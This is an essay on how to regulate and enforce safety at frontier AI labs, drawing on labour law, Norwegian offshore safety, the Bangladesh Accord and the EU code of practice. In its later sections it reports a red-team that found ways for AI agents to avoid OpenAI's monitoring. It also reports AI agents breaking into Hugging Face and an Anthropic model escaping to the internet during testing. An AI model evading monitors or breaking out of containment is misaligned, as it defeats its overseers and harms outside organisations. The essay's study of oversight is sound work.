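Courts may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but rarely as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American appeals court case, two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tug owners supplied them either. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A statute could go further and make compliance a complete defence, as some proposals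 for AI labs would. That would encourage labs to adopt the standard, but if the standard were weak, people it failed to protect would lose their right to compensation.

### When rival labs agree to hold back

Labs that agree to delay a dangerous model could be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a joint pause could easily count as a restriction of output, a classic cartel offence. To a customer or a prosecutor, labs that hold back a model for safety look much like producers who hold back supply to keep prices high, and the labs might have both motives.

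Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter labs even from agreements that courts would probably allow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on the market, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit. In December 2024 federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were legally safe.

Unions also restrict competition, because they stop workers from underbidding one another. American courts applied the Sherman Act to strikes and boycotts until Congress intervened. Congress declared in the Clayton Act of 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in 1932 it removed most labour disputes from the control of federal judges. The usual justification for treating unions differently is that a single worker has almost no bargaining power against a large employer. Courts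 later protected many agreements between unions and employers, because collective bargaining would be pointless if its results were illegal. For similar reasons, the EU's Court of Justice exempted collective agreements on pay and working conditions from competition law in 1999.

Frontier labs are among the most valuable companies in the world, so that justification does not apply to them. They could not get the exemption by inviting a union to join the agreement either. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the US Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union that had combined with manufacturers and contractors in New York to keep out equipment made elsewhere. A deal about when to release models would also restrict the market for a product.

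Labs would therefore need their own exemption. Felstead mainly suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages to the actual loss, where competition law normally allows triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could permit such restrictions if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time, and follow a transparent, reviewable process. The 2015 law that exempted companies sharing information about cyber threats is a precedent for exchanging safety data. Without new legislation, labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

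The safest course for labs is probably to ask the government to impose the limit. American law protects companies that lobby a legislature together, and a lab that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. Allied Tube lost this protection because it had packed a private association's meeting. The shared limits that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for in November would be easier to defend as legislation than as a contract between the two companies. Even with an American exemption, European competition authorities could still bring a case.

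### Labs abroad and open-weight developers

A country can impose legal duties on a foreign lab that sells there, even if the lab took no part in the negotiations. Norway applies extended agreements to all covered work done on its territory, and the EU's AI Act covers developers elsewhere who put systems on the European market. But if the lab keeps its staff, computers and assets abroad, the authorities can do little more than close their market to it.

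Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are harder to hold to a standard. They may have no customers or offices in the country, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Under a rule like Norway's, which makes contractors answerable for their subcontractors' wages, a company that hosts an open-weight model or builds a product on it could be answerable for whether the model meets the standard. A contractor can pay missing wages, but a company that downloads a model cannot supply test records that the developer never made. The rule would therefore push companies towards models with good test records, and it would not affect private users.

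The content of the standard matters as much as its legal form. If large labs write a standard around monitoring users and withdrawing faulty models, an open-weight developer cannot comply, however careful it is. Incorporating that standard into law would in effect ban open-weight releases. Goal-setting law is fairer, because the developer could try to show that it had removed the dangerous abilities before release. The EU's presumption of conformity also allows this, but the developer would have to make its case without a standard to rely on.

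A standard written into contracts and procurement rules binds any developer that wants the business, including foreign labs, and a cloud provider could refuse to host models that fail the standard. Insurance and liability only influence developers with something to lose, so a developer that gives its model away and owns nothing within a court's reach has little to fear from a lawsuit.

| Route | Coverage | Ease of revision | Democratic control |
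|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of an agreement by law | All firms doing the covered work in the country | Fairly easy, since the parties renegotiate and ask for a new decision | Moderate: a public board decides, but private parties write most of the terms |
| Incorporation of a fixed text | All firms under the law | Hard | Strong at adoption, weaker as the text ages |
| Incorporation of the current edition | All firms under the law | Easy | Weak, because a private committee changes the law |
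| Presumption of conformity | All firms under the law, though the standard is optional | Slow | Moderate: officials can reject the text but not rewrite it |
| Goal-setting law | All firms under the law, with a choice of method | Fairly easy, since the regulator updates its guidelines | Strong over goals, weaker over methods |
| Contract and insurance | Firms that want the deal or the cover | Easy at renewal | Weak |
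| Public procurement | Firms that want public contracts | Easy with each new contract | Moderate, through the government as customer |
| Liability | Firms with assets that a court can reach | Slow, case by case | Moderate: judges decide unless the legislature overrules them |

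## Enforcement: inspectors, safety representatives and arbitration

A standard that binds every firm in an industry can still change little if nobody checks compliance, or if inspectors overlook breaches, as OSHA inspectors did for years with parts of the agency's steel erection rule.

Negotiated systems usually divide enforcement among several groups. State inspectors have the most power, since they can fine a firm or close it, but they may spend only a day or two in a given workplace every few years. Safety representatives, whom workers elect from among themselves, are there every day and hear their colleagues' complaints. Joint committees of managers and workers take on problems that one representative cannot settle. Arbitrators and labour courts decide what an agreement requires when the parties disagree, but only if somebody brings a case.

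Norway gives its joint committees real authority. According to OSHwiki, the employer and the employees have equal votes and take turns to provide the chair, who has a casting vote, so each side wins the ties in alternate terms. The committee can order the employer to make specific improvements, as the Safety Forum's *Responsibilities, roles and models for bi/tripartite collaboration* (2019) explains. (The Safety Forum is a tripartite body for the Norwegian oil industry.)

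### The right to stop dangerous work

Norwegian law allows a safety representative to halt work without asking permission if the representative considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it (quoted in the Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*). The representative may stop only as much work as the danger requires and must tell the employer without delay. The work stays halted until the inspectors decide whether it may continue. The firm cannot claim its losses from the representative, even if the decision to halt work was wrong.

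The safety representative's right to stop work, which dates from 1977, shifts the burden of delay onto the employer. When a worker only complains, production continues until an inspector arrives, and the employer has no reason to hurry. A stoppage loses the employer money every hour until the dispute is decided. The threat alone probably settles many disputes, because it gives managers a reason to listen before work stops.

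The right covers only immediate danger, so it does little against slow hazards such as silica dust. It also depends on somebody being willing to use it. The Safety Forum heard that some oil companies found it harder to recruit representatives, because the role involved a lot of work, brought little recognition and might harm a career. A law can protect a representative from a claim for damages much more easily than from being quietly passed over for promotion.

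### The Kielland disaster and the move to self-checking

On 27 March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a drilling platform that housed workers on the Ekofisk field in the North Sea, lost one of its five legs in rough seas and capsized within 20 minutes. The accident killed 123 people, and 89 survived. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2021), which examines the government's work for parliament, later reviewed the official inquiry. The inquiry commission had traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a brace that supported the leg, where the builders had welded on a holder for an underwater microphone. The commission found paint inside cracks in the weld, so the cracks must have dated from the platform's construction.

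Det Norske Veritas, a private body that certifies ships, shared responsibility for the platform's safety inspections with the Norwegian Maritime Directorate. The authorities then involved Det Norske Veritas in the inquiry, although the commission was investigating its work. The Office of the Auditor General called this reprehensible and found that nobody had fully examined who was liable. It judged the inquiry's technical conclusions sound and saw no basis for a new inquiry, but 82% of the survivors had little or no trust in the original.

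Before the disaster, the state regulated offshore safety through detailed rules, checklists and official approval of equipment. From 1985 it set goals instead and made the companies responsible for interpreting them and checking their own compliance (Forseth and Rosness, 2018, *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations*). The regulator audits the companies' management systems and inspects some installations, but prefers discussion to formal sanctions.

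Unions and employers gained a regular role in this system through two bodies that the regulator chairs. The Regulatory Forum, set up in 1986, lets them comment on new rules while officials are drafting them. The Safety Forum followed in 2000, after a dispute that nearly ended their cooperation. Unions said that cost-cutting had made the platforms more dangerous, while the companies said that safety had never been better. The two sides had no agreed way to tell who was right, so the regulator began publishing yearly risk indicators with their help.

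### Two favourable reviews and a critical audit

An expert group reviewed the offshore system in 2013, and a working group of employers, unions and officials reviewed it again in 2017. Both concluded that it worked well and should continue, according to the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Follow-up of the HSE regime* (health, safety and environment). The experts also wanted the regulator to use its powers more clearly. The unions in the 2017 group questioned whether the regulator had enough authority, particularly when its inspectors kept finding the same faults. The same professor, Ole Andreas Engen, chaired both groups, so the second review was not a fully independent check on the first.

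The Office of the Auditor General (2019) was much harsher. It studied how the regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, dealt with four sites, mainly between 2013 and 2017, and found that this supervision had limited effect on the companies' safety work. During that period the regulator stopped a company's operations only once. It never used either type of fine available to it. It relied on what the companies told it at annual meetings to measure its own effect.

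The worst case was Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea that the Italian company Eni operated. Inspectors repeatedly found poor control of ignition sources, meaning equipment that could set off an explosion if gas leaked. In January 2016 the regulator let Eni start up on condition that it fixed the problem. Eni said it had done so, and the regulator accepted a presentation at a meeting without asking for documents or checking the platform. Equinor, Eni's partner in the field, wrote a critical report on the unfinished work, but the regulator never requested it. In September 2017 somebody reported concerns about the electrical system. The regulator inspected it and ordered Eni to stop production. By then the platform had been running for about a year and a half.

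Equinor, which runs more than 70% of Norway's petroleum activity, was involved in the other failures. Five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 had many of the same underlying causes, even though the regulator had repeatedly ordered the company to learn from them. At the Mongstad refinery, the regulator knew of recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. Yet in 2016 it audited the maintenance system without checking the plant itself, and a serious leak occurred later that year.

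The labour minister objected that these projects were unusually demanding and did not represent the regulator's overall work. Four chosen cases indeed cannot show how often supervision fails. But the auditors replied that the regulator had followed these sites more closely than most, which makes the failures harder to excuse.

Engen defended the system in Havtil's *Balancing trust and authority*. He argued that if the state had to check every valve, it would need far more staff and would take over responsibility that belongs to the companies. He added that frequent penalties might lead companies to plan for them. He still thought the regulator "could have been a bit firmer". Engen was arguing against American-style inspection, which the auditors had not demanded. They wanted the regulator to confirm that companies had repaired faults it had already found, and it could do that without inspecting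 every valve.

### What the offshore figures show

Excluding helicopter incidents, the regulator, now called Havtil, counted 32 near-misses in 2025 that could have become major accidents, down from a peak of 120 in 2002 (Havtil, 2026). Offshore workers suffered 23 serious injuries, or 0.53 per million hours worked, and none died. A worker died onshore at Mongstad in September, which Havtil described as the first death at an onshore petroleum plant since 2005.

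These figures cannot show whether the 1985 reform worked, because the project that produces them began only in 1999. Better technology could explain much of the later decline. The number of near-misses has also been roughly stable since 2013. In June 2026, a tripartite working group reported to the energy ministry that a range of indicators had worsened up to 2017 and most had improved since (Energidepartementet, *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel*, 2026). The improvement began around the time politicians and auditors told the regulator to be firmer, but the industry was also emerging from the upheaval that followed the 2014 fall in oil prices.

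Some of the figures depend on companies reporting their own failures. In 2025 they did not file the official form for 60% of the injuries, including 12 of the 23 serious ones, and Havtil learned of these only while checking its data. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year. About a quarter of the offshore workforce answered a survey, and more than 40% of them said poor maintenance had reduced safety.

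A majority of the 2026 working group called safety stable and high. According to NITO, an engineers' union with a seat on the group, the unions agreed that most indicators had improved but reported growing pressure in their relations with employers. Unlike in the quarrel of 2000, the parties accepted the same figures.

Forseth and Rosness's research on trust in the system, which drew on 37 group interviews with 105 people from the government and the industry, helps explain why the system has lasted and where it is weak. The regulator's staff described their discussions with companies as formal and ritualised, with each side playing a set role. Worker representatives attend alongside managers, and the regulator publishes its reports, so a company that ignores advice risks its reputation. The regulator can also escalate to orders and fines, so the two sides are not equal. But the interviews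 record only how people describe supervision, and cannot show whether it prevents accidents. Even a ministry official who admired the system wondered whether so much talking would "stand the test" after a disaster.

### Do inspectors and worker representatives reduce harm?

Between 2005 and 2012, Danish inspectors visited practically all companies. *Orchestration in Work Environment Policy Programs* (Hasle, Limborg and colleagues, 2017) reports in its introduction that there was no clear sign of a decisive improvement, but it does not test this. It does not compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, and the work it cites for the inspections dates from 2004, before the campaign began. Visiting every company also leaves no comparison group and gives inspectors less time at each one. The campaign may have prevented injuries, or it may have achieved nothing.

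Representatives inside the firm could make up for brief inspections, but their role in Denmark has changed. For *New roles for the OHS representatives*, Hasle and Seim (2014) interviewed two to six people at each of 60 workplaces selected from a national survey. They found that most representatives helped to solve practical problems, and almost none saw their job as defending colleagues' interests against management.

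Inspectors issued several enforcement notices to a food factory with about 35 permanent staff during an economic slump. New managers then put the safety representative in charge of safety full-time, and conditions improved substantially. At a financial firm with more than 4,000 employees, managers took over safety and cut the number of representatives. Some of the remaining representatives covered up to 15 sites and had little influence.

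Hasle and Seim warn that a representative who works closely with managers may start to think like them. Their study cannot show how often this happens or whether injuries rose, because they interviewed people at one point in time and did not measure injuries. They argue that the legal duty to elect representatives is essential, because many firms would otherwise leave safety to professional staff and give employees little say. An AI lab with a large safety team and no elected representatives is already in this position.

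American unions seem to strengthen government inspection. In *Enforcing OSHA*, David Weil (1991) used the agency's inspection records to compare unionised and non-unionised factories. Inspectors were more likely to visit the unionised ones, examined them more thoroughly and imposed higher penalties. Workers without a union also have the legal right to request an inspection and to have a representative accompany the inspector, but a union can tell workers about these rights and protect them if the employer retaliates.

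Weil's comparison measures enforcement, so it does not show that the extra inspections made anybody safer. Some of the difference may also arise because workers in dangerous factories are more likely to form unions, and controlling for size and industry cannot fully rule this out.

Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compares injuries at unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionised mines had roughly 15–30% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and roughly 30–80% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. However, unionised mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to underreporting at non-union mines, where miners or their employers leave many minor injuries unreported but can't easily hide a death or a lost hand.

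This is the best evidence here that worker organisation saves lives, but mines did not unionise at random, and unionised mines may have differed in ways the data did not capture, such as the quality of their managers. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit. Morantz also could not determine which union activity helped. The miners' national contract gave local safety committees the power to have workers removed from an area of imminent danger, much like the Norwegian right, but unions also trained miners and dealt with inspectors.

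Her result on reporting applies directly to AI. If one lab discloses 40 safety incidents and another discloses 5, the first may be more dangerous or merely more honest. A regulator that penalised labs by the number of incidents they disclosed would encourage them to disclose fewer. It could avoid this by judging labs by events that are hard to hide, such as a break-in at another company, and by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

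### Enforcement by contract in Bangladesh

On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that held several clothing factories. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed. Factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Private auditors working for Western brands had visited some of the factories.

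Within weeks, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord was a contract, so the unions could enforce it themselves. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Each brand paid for the programme according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.

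Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published their findings. Each factory received a schedule of repairs. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers could refuse to enter a building they thought unsafe and could complain to the Accord's staff.

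If the steering committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. Both brands settled after more than a year, and their names remain confidential. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers' rights.

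By the time the five-year contract ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards engineers first identified. Arbitration does not seem to have been the main reason, because a rival programme without unions as parties reported a similar share of repairs by the end of 2018. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies ran that programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. In both programmes, inspectors published their findings and factories risked losing their customers. Arbitration gave the unions a remedy against the brands, which are harder to discipline than factories because they are the customers.

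The Accord could not bind factory owners, the Bangladeshi government or anyone else who had not signed it. Owners resented outsiders who could cut off their business. After a long court dispute, a new council took over the inspections in 2020, with owners, brands and unions on its board. The contract also did not address low wages or cover many subcontractors.

An equivalent for AI would need a party with the standing to bring a case and customers willing to leave. Cloud companies could fill the brands' role by refusing to host a faulty model, but several of them own stakes in labs or build models themselves, so refusing would sometimes hurt their own investments.

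### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The labs have started to give outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

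| | Norwegian safety representative | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Their colleagues | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Each organisation and OpenAI, by agreement |
| What they can see | Their own work area | Much of what employees see | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| What they can do with their findings | Tell the employer, the joint committee or the inspectors | Publish, subject to narrow redactions | Publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
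| Power to stop work | Yes, if the danger is immediate | None announced | None announced |
| Basis of their position | Statute | Agreement with the lab | Agreement with the lab |

The lab does not employ the evaluators, so in that respect they are more independent than a safety representative. They also have far more expertise than most elected representatives and can speak to the public. But no law requires either lab to keep these particular evaluators, so a company that disliked their reports could decline to renew the arrangement. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. But those examiners belong to a government agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot send them away.

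Even without such powers, people with inside access can find problems that they could not find by reading a document. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report relied on the company's own text. That same month, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. For that study, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The regulator at Goliat skipped this kind of check when it accepted Eni's presentation.

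A right to stop work at a lab would help more with immediate dangers than with distant ones. Anyone who had seen OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face could have used it to halt them at once. Suppose a pause costs the lab $10 million a day and an official needs three days to decide whether work may resume, for a total of $30 million. If the feared accident would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold in California's law, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of that accident exceeds 3%. The case for a halt is weaker if the worry is that a model might behave badly a year after release, since a three-day pause would do little to prevent that.

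The Norwegian rule also relies on an inspector who can come quickly and judge the danger. No American agency has that job for AI. If a halt lasted until a slow or reluctant official acted, labs would fight the rule, and evaluators might hesitate to use it. If the halt lapsed after three days unless an official extended it, the lab could wait it out. Either version could work only after a government hired people able to decide within three days.

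Fines are currently a weak way to enforce safety rules. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what it gains from a breach. If a lab would gain $50 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $250 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, although the EU can fine much more. Evaluators inside the lab make detection more likely, but even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $50 million gain. For now, a lab has more to fear from bad publicity and lawsuits.

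Insiders can also report problems, as somebody did at Goliat. SB 53 forbids labs from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and brief directors every quarter. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law, but an AI model can be dangerous even when nobody has broken a law.

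METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so these protections in SB 53 do not cover them. What happens to an evaluator who goes to the attorney general against a lab's wishes therefore depends largely on the contract between the lab and the evaluator's organisation. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and their staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would extend federal protection to independent contractors. None of these laws would let an evaluator stop a training run, but they would make it safer to report concerns to someone who might stop the run.

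## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a set of safety rules for frontier labs that grew out of talks with the labs and their critics. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand participants could comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The code is voluntary, but it describes how developers can meet compulsory duties in the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to meet those duties.

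### Thirteen experts and a thousand commenters

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts that legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act late and left the rules for them underspecified. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 sets out these duties but doesn't specify which risks to look for or how soon to report an incident. The Act left such details to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025.

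The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, first leaned towards writing the code in private. It opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The office divided the work among four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, and chose academics and policy researchers to lead them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marta Ziosi, who later wrote the Carnegie guide to SB 53, was a vice-chair of the group on identifying risks.

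The chairs began with nearly 430 written submissions, according to *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). They published three drafts and took comments on each. Time was short throughout. Participants had until 28 November 2024 to comment on the first draft, published that month. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs admitted that they had refined individual measures without making sure that all the parts fitted together. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

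Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the campaigners' sources, never received the minutes organisers had promised. In the large meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants from these organisations could not unmute themselves and could only react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

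The drafting process was a consultation, because no participant had a vote or a veto. The chairs could keep a clause every participant disliked or drop one they all wanted, whereas the four union members on OSHA's crane committee could together block a text. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then decided whether the code was adequate. A dissatisfied campaign group could do little except leave, as Reporters Without Borders did. Others stayed because they feared the text would get weaker without them.

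The labs could withhold their signatures, and a code that no major lab signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the drafters therefore had to offer the companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using. They pointed out that it could approve the code without any signatures, and that a lab that refused to sign would still have to prove by other means that it complied with the Act. They also reported that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text as the process neared its end. If so, the last weeks resembled a negotiation between the Commission and those companies, with everyone else excluded. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, so he knew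 the institution well, but the article is advocacy and doesn't explain how he learned of the companies' access.

### Three provisions from first draft to final text

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
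| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, with the circumstances left open | Independent evaluators required, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses, with no deadlines | Serious incidents only, with a first report due in 2 to 15 days |

The evidence of lobbying is clearest for discrimination. The second draft split the list of risks into a compulsory part and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued in papers for the member states that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft moved discrimination to the weaker category.

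CDT, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's own preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that Members of the European Parliament complained the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

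The companies did, however, have a legal argument that discrimination falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and an old, weak model can reject job applicants by race as easily as a new one. The chairs read the definition the same way when explaining which developers the code should cover, so they may have moved discrimination because the argument convinced them. The matching papers prove that two competitors coordinated their lobbying, but not that the lobbying decided the outcome.

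Automated AI research was also dropped from the compulsory list, and no published lobby paper shows who wanted it removed. The omission looks more serious now than it did in 2025, because Anthropic and METR have argued for much of 2026 about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's threshold for this risk. Signatories may still have to consider automated AI research as a source of other risks, such as loss of control.

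The first draft included questions for participants about when independent external testing would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and who would be qualified to do it. The final text requires external evaluation with two exceptions. A lab may skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. A lab could interpret either exception broadly. A representative of a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry had pushed back on external evaluation, though far less than on copyright. The requirement still survived, whereas California's legislators removed theirs from SB 53.

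Incident reporting became more precise but narrower. The Act already required developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code added deadlines of two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But labs no longer have to report near-misses separately. Norway's offshore regulator relies on near-misses to judge whether a major accident is becoming more likely, because the accidents themselves are too rare to show a trend. AI catastrophes are rarer still, so the AI Office lost a useful source of early warnings.

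### Overreach, privileged access and the chairs' defence

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. In January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were heavily outnumbered, but the workshops gave them more of the chairs' time than their share of participants suggests.

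Campaigners also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, a French consultancy, was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the code. Intellera, an Italian consultancy, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third was CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission had already denied that technology companies had better access than others.

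The contractors mostly organised meetings and communications, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising a thousand comments can influence which ones the chairs notice. The campaigners did not present an example of a slanted summary, and an expert they consulted said that business ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. Using contractors with no AI companies among their clients or members would have avoided the question of a conflict.

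The chairs' own account, published with the final text, appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but judged the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They were more worried about what would happen next. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring, and a team to follow technical developments, because nobody had that job. They also warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which once covered a handful of models, could soon cover hundreds. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

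### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). By March 2026 there were 24, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. In September, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon and IBM. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

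The Commission warns that some names may take time to appear, so the decline may partly reflect record-keeping. The frontier labs have stayed. Meta, the main American holdout, announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. That was five months before the final text was published, so its refusal is poor evidence about whether the text was too strict. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

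### A voluntary code on top of compulsory duties

The code creates no legal obligations of its own. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following it does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Only a harmonised standard could do that, and none exists for these models. The Commission could therefore find that a developer followed the code but still broke the law.

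A developer that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show that its own methods meet them, much as companies must under Britain's and Norway's goal-setting safety laws. Nemitz and Oueslati add that American courts could treat ignoring the code as a failure to take reasonable care. That is plausible, though no court has yet ruled on it.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate a developer, order it to change anything or fine it, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. It can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to The Next Web, the unit in charge had 36 people when these powers took effect, about a third of the number the chairs had recommended.

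### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He writes that the office now expected every developer to have prepared its documents and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

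Two incidents from the summer soon became the main subject. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

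In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

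### Whether the Act covers tests inside a lab

Both break-ins happened during testing, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot punish either company for them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

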